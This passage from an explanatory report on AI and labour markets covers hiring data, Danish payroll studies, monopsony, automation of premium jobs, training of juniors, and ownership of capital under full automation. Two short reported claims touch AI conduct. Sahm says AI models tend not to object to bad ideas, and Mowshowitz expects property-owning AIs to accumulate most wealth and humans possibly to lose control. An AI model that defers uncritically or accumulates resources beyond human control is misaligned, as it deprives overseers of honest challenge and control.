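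The report's data on job adverts bear more directly on AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the economy it hardly changed. If the average in those industries was 20%, the share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. This is a small shift compared with Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level jobs could go.

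### Studies that find little effect

In an analysis dated 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. It also found no clear sign that the mix of occupations had changed as AI arrived in workplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Results for the whole workforce are a good test of claims about mass unemployment, but they are not detailed enough to show a loss confined to young workers in certain occupations.

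In a July 2026 essay, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also saw no significant impact on the American labour market yet, drawing on 18 months of the company's research and on official statistics. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. Unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

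McCrory's employer has an interest in reassuring the public, although his finding contradicts its chief executive. A bigger weakness is that comparing unemployment across occupations largely misses people who never got a first job, the group that the ADP records suggest AI has harmed.

The results also depend on how researchers score exposure. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) repeats one analysis with ten different exposure scores. All ten associate higher exposure with lower employment after 2022, but the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. With a composite of the scores, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with a 0.14 percentage point drop in employment, about a quarter of the effect on young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported. Scores based on what people ask chatbots also correlate only weakly with the AI use that workers report in each occupation.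 Anyone who relies on a single score, including McCrory, may be partly measuring who likes a particular product.

### Two answers from Denmark

Researchers can test this more directly in Denmark, where they can link surveys of AI use to official records of every worker's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares changes in earnings and hours between people who took up chatbots and people who didn't (a difference-in-differences method). It finds effects close to zero for both workers and whole workplaces, and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for heavy users, workplaces that had invested a lot in AI, and early-career jobs.

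Daily work changed much more than pay. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, workers reported getting more done, and many had new tasks such as checking the AI's output or building it into company systems. Some workers who adopted chatbots also moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few moved to raise average earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that technology can reshape work long before it affects earnings or hours. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect new tasks like these to support wages, but the tasks haven't raised wages yet.

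A second Danish study, from the country's central bank, has later data and found an effect on employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly pay records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. These firms were larger than others and employed more people in exposed occupations, so the study compares each firm's employment with the path it was already on. Two years later, employment at adopters had fallen 6% further behind its path than employment at non-adopters had. By late 2025 the difference was 11%.

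The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers. They hired fewer people rather than laying workers off, and their hiring was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others. Wages didn't change. The losses were too small to show up in total Danish employment, and adoption explains only about a quarter of the jobs that exposed industries lost.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard's result covers the two years to late 2024, and most of the central bank's gap opened after that. An 11% loss confined to small firms could also disappear in an average dominated by large workplaces. One weakness of the bank's estimate is that firms don't adopt AI at random. A small firm that expected poor sales might have bought AI to save money and would have hired fewer people anyway, and comparing it with its own past doesn't fully solve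 this. Still, records from two countries now show employers cutting back on hiring, mostly in occupations exposed to AI, while leaving pay unchanged. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a Brookings review of recent studies, calls claims about harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about whether AI caused the drop in hiring, but a little too cautious about whether hiring has fallen in exposed occupations.

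### Losses and gains that cancel out

A small change in total employment can hide large gains and losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and tests for both with official records that separate jobs at newly opened workplaces from changes at existing ones. Between the end of 2022 and early 2026, new workplaces in the typical American industry added jobs equal to 16.2% of the industry's 2019 employment, while existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6%, for a net gain of 2.6%.

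If AI were destroying jobs at old firms while new firms hired the displaced workers, highly exposed industries should show bigger losses at existing workplaces and bigger gains at new ones. Across the 72 industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure goes with 1.09% fewer jobs at existing workplaces and 0.24% more at new ones, but both differences are well within the margin of error. The estimate for total jobs is 0.85% fewer, and the data are consistent with anything from about 2.8% fewer to 1.1% more. The industry figures therefore can't confirm the pattern or rule it out.

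Averages across people can mislead in the same way. *Position* (2026), which urges machine-learning researchers to work on predicting AI's effects on labour, notes that they can hide changes in promotion paths, the spread of wages and the risks to particular groups. In the Stanford result, for example, the most exposed occupations grew by about 4% overall while their youngest workers fell far behind.

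Employers also differ in how quickly they act on what AI can do. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in November 2026 that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work the council did when it had roughly 35 staff, though he wasn't proposing to cut the staff. People who doubt that layoffs are merely delayed think managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Casey Mulligan, another economist who worked at the council, found that AI tools he built in two federal offices increased the demand for economists. Even in radiology, training posts reached a record 1,451 in 2025, according to ProMarket.

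### What the figures can say about stronger AI

Studies that find no effect are often weaker evidence than they look, because workers have so far used AI for only part of their time. *How Much Labour Displacement* (2026) gives a method for calculating how much displacement a null result can exclude, by linking the change in an occupation's employment to the share of work time spent using AI. If people use AI for 3% of their work time and each hour of use removes half an hour of human work, employment falls by about 1.5%. A study that can only rule out effects above 2% would miss this. If AI use later rose to 40% of work time and each hour still removed half an hour, employment would fall by about 20%.

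The response might not stay the same. Lower costs could bring in more customers, or an AI that did whole jobs could remove more than half an hour of work for each hour of use. We can't tell from the 2023 to 2026 data, because almost all of it describes AI that helped with pieces of a job. McCrory attributes the lack of displacement to what Claude can't yet do. Its abilities are "stubbornly jagged", he writes, and it doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database. That is a good reason to accept his one-year forecast, but it offers little reassurance about an AI without those gaps.

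Most of the studies also compare workers who are more exposed to AI with workers who are less exposed, so they would miss the effect if AI lowered pay by 5% in every occupation. National figures would show that fall, but they also change with interest rates, immigration and other factors, so nobody could be sure how much of it AI had caused.

In several of the models described earlier, including Korinek and Suh's, wages rise before they collapse. Both optimists and pessimists would expect rising or steady wages in 2026, so such wages do little to show which side is right. They do count against the view that AI was already causing mass redundancy.

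Forecasters have badly overestimated the threat to jobs before. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, cites a prominent study that found about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth. Economists still disagree, years later, about how many jobs industrial robots and competition from China eliminated, so it may take years to agree on what AI did to employment even in the period these studies cover.

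The difference between young and experienced workers is probably the most useful evidence about the future. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from mentors. If tacit knowledge is what has protected experienced workers, they are safe only while AI is slow to learn from practice. Companies are already giving AI agents long tasks in real workplaces, where agents that can watch and remember could pick up this knowledge. If losses spread to workers in their thirties and forties, or pay fell for people who kept their jobs, that would be much stronger evidence of approaching redundancy than any further decline in the hiring of beginners.

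## How do employers' power and labour-market rules change who loses?

The same fall in demand for labour can leave people with low pay in one country and no job in another. Suppose five workers' labour is worth $50, $40, $30, $25 and $22 an hour to employers, and AI cuts each figure by 40%. As before, a person needs $20 an hour to live.

| Value of an hour before AI | Value after AI | Pay with no wage floor | Pay with a $20 minimum wage |
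|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $40 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| $30 | $18 | $18 | No job |
| $25 | $15 | $15 | No job |
| $22 | $13.20 | $13.20 | No job |

The first country has full employment and the second has 60% unemployment, but the same three people are economically redundant in both. Like minimum wages, union contracts can set a wage floor. So can unemployment benefits, because few people take a job that pays less than staying at home. Habit can act as a floor too. In the American and Danish payroll records, employers who needed fewer people hired less and left pay alone, so even in the United States a fall in demand may reduce jobs before it reduces pay.

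### When workers can't easily leave

The table assumes that workers receive everything their last hour adds. An employer with monopsony power pays less:

wage = marginal product × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

Here ε measures how readily workers join or leave a firm in response to its pay. If ε is 4, a firm that raises wages by 1% ends up with 4% more staff, because fewer people quit and more apply.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers on $20 an hour. To attract one more, it must raise everyone's pay by 0.25%, or five cents. The new worker costs $20 an hour in wages plus $5 in raises for the others. The firm stops hiring when another worker would add less than $25, so its workers receive $20 of a $25 marginal product, or 80%. They would receive half if attracting 1% more workers took a 1% raise (an ε of 1), and all of it if they could leave instantly for an equally good job.

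If AI raises a worker's marginal product from $25 to $30 and ε, the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, stays at 4, pay rises from $20 to $24. If ε drops to 2, the wage is $30 × 2/3, so pay stays at $20 and the employer keeps the whole gain. AI could cause such a drop by making rival firms hire less, since people are slow to quit when they expect a long search for their next job.

EPI, an American think tank close to the labour movement, credits technology with most or all of the typical American worker's modest pay rise since 1979. It argues that workers lost more pay through their shrinking bargaining power than technology could have added. Brookings also says that bargaining power and union membership were declining decades before AI.

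Monopsony is one reason a modest minimum wage can raise pay while eliminating few jobs. With a floor of $23, the firm in the example no longer has to raise everyone's pay to recruit, so another worker costs $23 and adds $25. Pay rises, and the firm may hire more workers. But if AI then cuts the marginal product to $18, the same floor eliminates the job. Studies of past minimum wages are therefore reassuring only about work that is still worth more than the floor.

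### Automation aimed at good pay

Employers can also respond to high pay by buying machines. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) study workers who earn a wage premium, which is pay above what their skills would earn elsewhere. The premium may come from a union contract, a licence, custom, or an employer who pays well to keep people motivated.

Suppose a factory pays $27 an hour to a worker who could earn $20 elsewhere, a premium of 35%. A machine can do the job for $24 an hour. The firm saves $3 an hour by switching, and the worker loses $7. The country is $4 an hour worse off, because it spends $24 on a machine to free an hour of labour that produces only $20 in the next job. Without the premium, the firm would have kept the worker.

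Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this on American data from 1980 to 2016, covering 500 groups of workers defined by education, age, sex and ethnicity. They identified premium jobs in three ways, using pay gaps between industries and occupations, pay losses after layoffs, and low quit rates. Each measure could partly reflect skills that surveys miss, but all three showed automation pushing people out of premium jobs. The jobs they lost paid an average premium of about 35%.

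Within the groups most exposed to automation, workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay fell furthest behind, while the worst-paid had no wage premium to lose. Automation therefore narrowed pay gaps within groups, such as men without a college degree, but widened the gap between them and graduates. The two economists attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups to automation. Lower demand for the groups' labour accounts for 42 of the 52 percentage points, and lost premiums account for the other ten.

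The effect on productivity was larger. Cheaper production should have raised American productivity by 3% over the period, but moving people into less productive jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain, leaving between 0.3% and 1.3%. Dizikes (2026) quotes Acemoglu's explanation in the MIT News article *Study*: "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

This result depends on wage premiums that don't adjust. If the worker in the example had accepted $23 to keep the job, the firm would have had no reason to buy the machine, and the worker would still have earned $3 more than elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo also note that the waste disappears when workers and firms bargain efficiently over jobs as well as pay. Monopsony gives employers the same incentive to automate even without a premium. An employer who pays $20, but for whom each extra worker costs $25, would also buy the $24 machine.

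AI could undermine good jobs even where it replaces nobody. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models jobs in which contracts can't specify effort, so firms pay well to get people to try hard. AI makes satisfactory work easy to produce, so firms must offer a bigger reward to get someone to do much better. They may then settle for low effort at low pay, even when well-paid, high-effort jobs would create more total value. In the model, this can hurt workers and sometimes profits.

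Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, adds that people may enjoy a job less once they know a machine could do it. If wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of that loss even if they keep their jobs. These results are theoretical, and neither study measures how common such cases are.

### Robots in America and Germany

Industrial robots offer a historical test of whether institutions matter. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

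Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots reduced manufacturing employment there too, but that new service jobs fully offset the losses. Existing factory workers were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different and better job. Most of the burden fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. Some went to university instead of taking vocational training.

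German institutions probably explain some of the difference. Elected works councils have a say in redundancies and transfers, and vocational training makes it easier to move a machinist to another task. But Germany also makes many of the robots it uses and exports much of what they help to produce, so demand for its factories' output held up better. Two countries are too few to separate these causes. AI's clearest effects so far look similar to the German pattern, with fewer openings for young people. Strong protection for existing workers can shift losses onto people who don't yet have a job.

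### How fast can people change jobs?

An occupation, like the firm that hired fewer replacements, can shrink without layoffs if enough people leave anyway. But if 40 of its 1,000 workers leave in a year when employers need 15% fewer people, employers hire nobody and dismiss 110. The experienced workers among them then have to start again in another occupation.

Retraining or moving for work is expensive, and workers may not recover the cost. Suppose two years of retraining cost a dismissed bookkeeper $80,000 in fees and lost pay, and lead to a job paying $15,000 a year more than the best alternative. The bookkeeper would need a little over five years in the new job to recover the cost. If AI replaces the bookkeeper there after four years, the bookkeeper has earned back only $60,000 and would have been better off not retraining. Moving carries a similar risk, because when a town's main employer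 shrinks, homes there lose value just as their owners need the money to leave.

When many occupations shrink at once, displaced workers have fewer other occupations to move into. A redundant accounts clerk might normally move into customer service, but AI is also reducing hiring there. The number of people between jobs grows too. If 1% of workers lose their occupation each year and take a year to find another, about 1% of the workforce is in transition at any time. If 5% lose theirs each year and take two years to find another, the figure is 10%, or 17 million people in the United States.

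Earlier shocks suggest that a place can recover even if the people who lost their jobs there don't. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, who directed the White House National Economic Council under Bill Clinton, recounts research by David Autor and co-authors on American towns hit by Chinese imports. He writes that employment there eventually recovered through health, education and other services, but that it took a long time and the new jobs went more to people entering the workforce than to the displaced factory workers.

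In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market analyst Guy Berger (2026) expects a long series of such shocks, staggered over years and probably decades, though each will be fast for the workers it hits. He is reasonably confident that AI won't cause lasting unemployment on the scale of 2009–13, but he expects falling wages and costly moves for many of the workers affected. His argument depends on the shocks being staggered, and general-purpose AI is the technology most likely to make them coincide, since one model can improve at accounting, law and programming in the same month.

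Resistance might slow the transition. Some forecasts suggest that advanced AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year. The growth economist Ben Jones, cited by the free-market think tank AEI, argues that growth this fast would make skills and equipment obsolete at unprecedented speed, and that their owners would probably try to block it. A slower pace could also be better for wages, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but professions with a licensing board can block change more easily than call-centre staff can.

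### Who trains the next generation of experts?

Firms often hire beginners to do routine work, and the beginners learn the trade by doing it. If AI does the routine work, firms may save money now but lack experienced people later.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, started this argument among economists in October 2026 when he told Axios that, if he had to choose between 20 of the council's staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman replied on 1 November, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman 2026), that 20 may have been too low. He estimated that ten people with AI could do most of the council's work, which implies replacing about 25.

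He compared two jobs he had held at the council. As a junior staffer in the Clinton years he tracked data, wrote short memos and drafted speeches for Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. He thinks AI, guided by those two, could do 95% of that job. The rest was errands, such as fetching Stiglitz a new tie. As chairman he briefed the president, testified to Congress and argued in meetings, which AI can't do for him. He writes that the difference is in the tasks, not in talent or seniority. Some senior economists on the council also spend their days analysing data, so he considers them more replaceable than junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions.

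But Furman also writes that he wouldn't be the person he is without that first job. ПРАЙМ's *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg piece, reports his warning that AI's biggest risk may be to how people learn the professions that remain.

Claudia Sahm, an economist who worked at the council and the Federal Reserve, makes the same point against Furman. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports that she listed what his own staff went on to do, such as founding the Yale Budget Lab and running economic policy at the Treasury. She also thinks beginners are useful before they become experts. In 凤凰网's *"用AI换掉20个经济学家"引论战* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, she argues that the council exists mainly to stop bad ideas, that people who haven't yet absorbed all of economics are often the best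 at noticing that something is wrong, and that AI models tend not to object.

Researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) call entry-level tasks "the curriculum" through which workers build their skills. Firms might still cut these tasks because AI can raise the net cost of training. For example, a trainee lawyer might cost a firm $70,000 in pay and $30,000 in a partner's time each year, and do routine work worth $90,000. The firm loses $10,000 a year, which it expects to recover later. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the trainee's work saves the firm only that much, and the yearly loss rises to $95,000.

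In theory the trainee could pay for the training by accepting a lower wage. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this bargain, with novices taking less pay to work beside skilled experts because they will earn more afterwards. But in the example the trainee would have to pay the firm $25,000 a year, which few graduates could afford and minimum-wage laws would forbid. The firm is also reluctant to pay for the training, because a rival can hire the lawyer afterwards. Monopsony helps workers in this one respect, because a firm has more reason to train staff who can't easily leave.

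Employers can instead redesign entry-level jobs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked respondents whether they would use AI rather than hire another entry-level employee, describing the work either as standardised or as needing judgment and knowledge of the context. It concludes that the work juniors do matters, and that being junior doesn't by itself make someone replaceable. But giving beginners harder work requires more supervision, and each firm would still prefer its competitors to do the training.

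If enough firms stop training, experienced people will become scarce and their pay will rise, which gives AI companies more incentive to automate their work too. The shortage would matter only if AI failed to learn the senior work before the current experts retired. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, imagines AI systems replacing ageing experts because there are too few young experts to succeed them, and said this looked like "a disaster waiting to happen".

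### Licences, unions and insurance

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses to AI's effects on work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Licensing is the clearest example of a brake. A rule that a doctor must read every scan, or that a lawyer must sign every filing, keeps a person in the job however good the software becomes. It also gives customers someone to hold responsible.

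The objection to licences is that they raise pay, which encourages firms to automate. Firms will automate everything except the signature, and the profession may then need far fewer members, as radiology might if doctors only approved AI reports. Customers also pay more, and the people who benefit are those who already hold the licence.

Unions can raise pay towards workers' marginal product where employers have monopsony power, and they can bargain for a share of the savings from AI. But higher pay can also lead firms to automate, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, where a firm facing a $27 wage buys a $24 machine instead. A union can avoid this by negotiating over headcount, retraining and the introduction of new technology as well as pay. Few American unions now have enough members to demand that.

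Wage insurance reduces the income people lose when they move from a good job to a lower-paid one, but it doesn't prevent the job loss. A typical scheme pays part of the gap between the old wage and the new one for a limited time. Someone who goes from $40 an hour to $26 might receive half the difference, or $7 an hour, for two years. This encourages people to take a new job early instead of holding out for one like the last. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a scheme of this general type, with cost estimates.

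But insurance replaces income a person has lost, so it can't help a graduate whom nobody has hired, and the evidence of harm from AI is strongest for graduates. It also works only if the new job pays enough to live on when the payments end.

### Sperling's full-employment programme

Sperling (November 2026) argued in *On AI* that governments should aim for full employment and create jobs instead of compensating people for losing them, because sending everyone an equal payment would mean accepting joblessness and using up the money needed to prevent it. Low unemployment also gives workers bargaining power. In the monopsony formula it raises ε, because people who can find another job quickly don't have to put up with low pay.

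He would pay for what he calls double dignity jobs, which give the worker a decent living and help someone who needs it. He points to shortages in schools and disability support. Eight million American pupils attend schools without a single counsellor, schools have one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils, and about 1.5 million support workers serve 8 to 16 million people with disabilities such as autism and cerebral palsy. To illustrate what is affordable, he suggests funding or partly subsidising 20 million such jobs, equal to about 12% of the American labour force, at $75,000 each. That comes to $1.5 trillion a year.

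The programme also includes wage insurance or training support, paid leave, larger tax credits for low earners and a minimum wage well above $15 an hour. Sperling concedes that a much higher minimum could eliminate some jobs, but argues that the new public jobs would more than replace them. Others have proposed a direct job guarantee. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports that Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour. Unlike a minimum wage, a guarantee raises pay by giving people another job they can take, so it doesn't put anyone out of work altogether.

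Cost and scale are the main difficulties. If AI displaced a third of American workers, employing them all at $75,000 each would cost about $4.25 trillion a year. Many displaced workers would be unsuited to care work or wouldn't want it, and Sperling rejects the idea that every coder can become a carer. Governments might also spend the grants on jobs they would have funded anyway, though he would make it a condition of the grants that they don't.

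He points out that young men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal work programme, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But they later entered an economy that badly needed workers, and it is uncertain whether an economy with AI that can replace human reasoning would. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) treats supporting people financially as "the more tractable" problem and finding them work as the harder one.

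### If AI could do every task

Most of these measures depend on employers still needing people. Suppose AI can do everything, and an hour of typical human work saves $5 worth of compute. If monopsony power held pay at $4 an hour, ending it would raise pay to $5. A $20 minimum wage would leave most people without a job. A strike would do little harm to a firm that can run without its workers, and retraining would lead to another $5 job. Wage insurance would pay a worker who used to earn $40 half the difference, for a total of $22.50 an hour, but only for two years.

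Licences could still protect workers whose jobs machines can do, because the protection comes from law. But they would mainly help licence holders, as with the reserved jobs described earlier.

Public jobs could still work for everybody if the government had the money. Sperling designed his programme for a future in which AI doesn't end most human work, but the government could pay people to look after one another even if machines were cheaper. Some people receiving care would prefer a person anyway. If the government paid $25 an hour for work that a machine could do for $5, though, $20 of each hour's pay would be a transfer, and the government would have to raise that money from whoever owned the machines.

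## If machines did most of the work, who would receive the income?

People could be economically redundant and still live well if they had enough income from something other than work. The economy would have to be rich enough to support them, and they would need either property of their own or a government that paid them.

Suppose a country produces $100,000 per person each year and pays 60% of it in wages. AI then raises output fivefold, but the share paid in wages falls to 10%, so average wages drop from $60,000 per person to $50,000. If the government distributes another 10% of the new output equally, everyone receives a further $50,000. An average worker with no capital then has $100,000, equal to the country's entire output per person before AI. Owners of capital still keep $400,000 per person in the population, ten times what they received before.

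| | Output per head | Average wages | Equal payment | Income of an average worker without capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $60,000 | None | $60,000 |
| Output rises fivefold, labour share 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Output rises fivefold, labour share 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Output rises by a fifth, labour share 10% | $120,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |

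In the third row nearly everyone is redundant, but they live almost as well as before. In the last row the economy has hardly grown, and the government would have to share out 40% of output to bring people back to $60,000.

Patel worries about a case like the last row, which he calls the "messy middle", where AI replaces many people but costs nearly as much as they did. Trammell replies in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that this is possible but unlikely, because technology that could automate that many jobs would probably make the economy grow very fast. Imas sees a political danger in slow change. Governments sent out money quickly in the pandemic because it was an emergency, but he thinks they may do little for people who move one by one into worse-paid jobs.

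### Why the savings of the rich used to raise wages

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work.

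They use wells in a desert to explain why, in the past, the rich could keep saving without taking an ever larger share of income. Suppose ten wells earn their owners $100 a day each. If the owners dig ten more, water becomes plentiful and each well might earn only $40. The owners' income falls from $1,000 to $800 a day even though they own twice as many wells, and everyone else gets cheap water. Machines that need workers are similar. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands, so extra hammers earn less and less, while hands become more valuable. Most estimates of how easily machines replace labour support this account, and capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

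If robots need no workers, each additional robot brings in about as much income as the last, because a shortage of workers can't limit what it produces. Owners who double their robots therefore roughly double their income, and capital's share approaches 100%, as in Restrepo's model. Trammell and Patel call this full automation, meaning that machines can make everything people want, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages might even be high.

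Differences in saving would then have large effects. Suppose two families each own $1 million of machines that earn 10% a year, and neither earns wages. One reinvests 80% of its income and the other 40%. After 50 years the first has about $47 million and the second about $7 million. Today a family that spends its fortune can go back to work, and young people without an inheritance can save from their pay. Neither would be possible under full automation, so a person's wealth would depend on how much their parents had and how much of it they passed on.

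### Who owns the machines now?

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

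But different kinds of wealth would probably earn different returns. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes. A suburban house doesn't help anyone build robots or run data centres, so company shares would gain much more, and share ownership has a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. The last column below shows what each group would receive if the country in the first example paid out its whole $500,000 per person to shareholders.

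| American households by wealth | Portion of public shares they own | Average income per head if shareholders received everything |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $27 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $2.2 million |
| Next 40% | 6% | $75,000 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $10,000 |

On average, people in the third group would be better off than they were on wages of $60,000, but the poorest half would be far worse off. Many of them would have nothing, since 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

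Much of the gain from AI might never reach the stock market. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this to the growing importance of secret technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Ordinary savers can't easily invest in a private firm during its fastest growth, although they may own a small part of it through a public company, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI.

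Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 lets anyone with a brokerage account buy its shares, but the gains a company made while it was private go to its founders, employees and earlier investors. Trammell had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to go public and thinks it will become easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy. A listing doesn't help people with no savings, though.

### What happens to poor countries?

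For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. They have many workers who produce little because they lack good equipment and methods, so these countries can grow quickly by importing both. If robots can replace workers, low wages no longer give a company a reason to build a factory in a poor country. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they have when robots replace workers.

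Oil and minerals would help poor countries only a little. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa. Trammell therefore thinks that poor countries should start buying shares in the AI supply chain now, through national funds or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Imas is less sure that owning AI companies will be essential. Electricity mostly benefited its users, whereas social media companies kept much of the gain from their products. If free AI models remain only months behind the best ones, firms in Nigeria could use the free models as easily as firms in California. That would help Nigerian businesses, but Nigeria's workers would still have to compete with the machines.

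### What the critics dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. It would do so if machines could replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital kept growing forever relative to labour. But investors add machines only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete, so it might lose 30% of its value in a year. If savers also want 3%, each new machine must earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines there already are. If the return falls below that, capital stops growing, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%.

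If capital's share were 80% in the country that became five times richer, average wages would be $100,000, two-thirds higher than at the start. Workers' wages therefore depend heavily on whether labour's share settles at 20% or keeps falling. But the 33% hurdle is a smaller obstacle than it looks. If machines lose 30% of their value because new ones are 30% cheaper, the same money buys 43% more machines. The number of machines competing with people can therefore keep growing even if their total value doesn't.

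Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, objects for different reasons in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if AI could do everything, everyone could have everything, so it might not matter who owned the robots. He finds it odd to imagine that such powerful AI would still be subject to human control and today's property laws. He also expects people to keep wanting things that other people make, which would create work. Trammell and Patel assume that people with plenty would still resent others who had more. Thompson replies that if that resentment persists, so should the desire for human company and human art.

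Thompson is right that a fully automated economy could produce enough to give everyone a comfortable life. But robots would serve whoever their owners chose, so people without money would still need someone to give them some. He may be right that property rules would change, but he doesn't explain who would change them, or in whose favour.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks the premises are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that even when AI is better than people at everything, humans will still own nearly all the capital and everyone will keep respecting property rights. Mowshowitz expects AIs that are allowed to own property to end up with most of it, because they would be the best investors. He doesn't mind if somebody else owns a galaxy as long as he has plenty himself, but he worries that the rich can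 turn wealth into power. If people did stay in control, he thinks a very small tax would let everyone live in great comfort.

The example at the start supports him on the size of the tax, since 10% of output was enough. Trammell and Patel want to stop a few people from owning nearly everything, which would take a much larger tax, so the two sides disagree partly about aims. His objection about control is harder to answer, because all the remedies below depend on people being able to collect taxes from whoever runs the machines.

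### Who would buy what the machines made?

In the growth models described earlier, an economy without wages still has buyers, because the owners of capital buy its products, and much of what they buy is new machines. Many people suspect that such an economy would instead collapse because nobody could afford what it produced. A widely read scenario by the research firm Citrini described a recession that begins when AI replaces white-collar workers and they stop spending. It is unclear whether owners would spend as much as the models assume.

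Suppose firms produce $500,000 worth of goods per person. Workers earn $50,000 of this and spend it all, and owners receive the other $450,000. If owners spend $100,000 on themselves and $350,000 on new machines, everything sells. If they spend only $100,000 on each, half the goods go unsold, and firms cut production.

Imas set out what it would take for AI to shrink the economy in this way in an essay, which he discussed in the Empiricrafting podcast episode *Alex Imas*. The rich would have to reach a point where they wanted nothing more. They would also have to leave their savings idle instead of investing them, which could happen if interest rates had already fallen as low as they could go. The central bank and the government would then both have to fail to respond. Imas considers this combination very unlikely. When Trammell read a draft, he called the essay "pretty dumb" because the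 conditions were so implausible, and Imas replied that their implausibility was the point.

Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's hosts, worries about the opposite problem. In his model, young workers save for retirement and old people spend their savings, so when robots move income from the young to the old, society saves less. Later generations then have advanced technology but too few machines, and live in poverty. Imas found that this happens only within a narrow range of saving rates. Benzell concedes that even one patient group, such as a university endowment, could undo it by investing at the high interest rates that would follow.

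So the economy would probably have enough buyers, but most of them wouldn't be the people who had lost their jobs. Imas adds that weak demand could still keep output below what the technology allows, and that many people could become much worse off while national income grew.

### What could a government tax?

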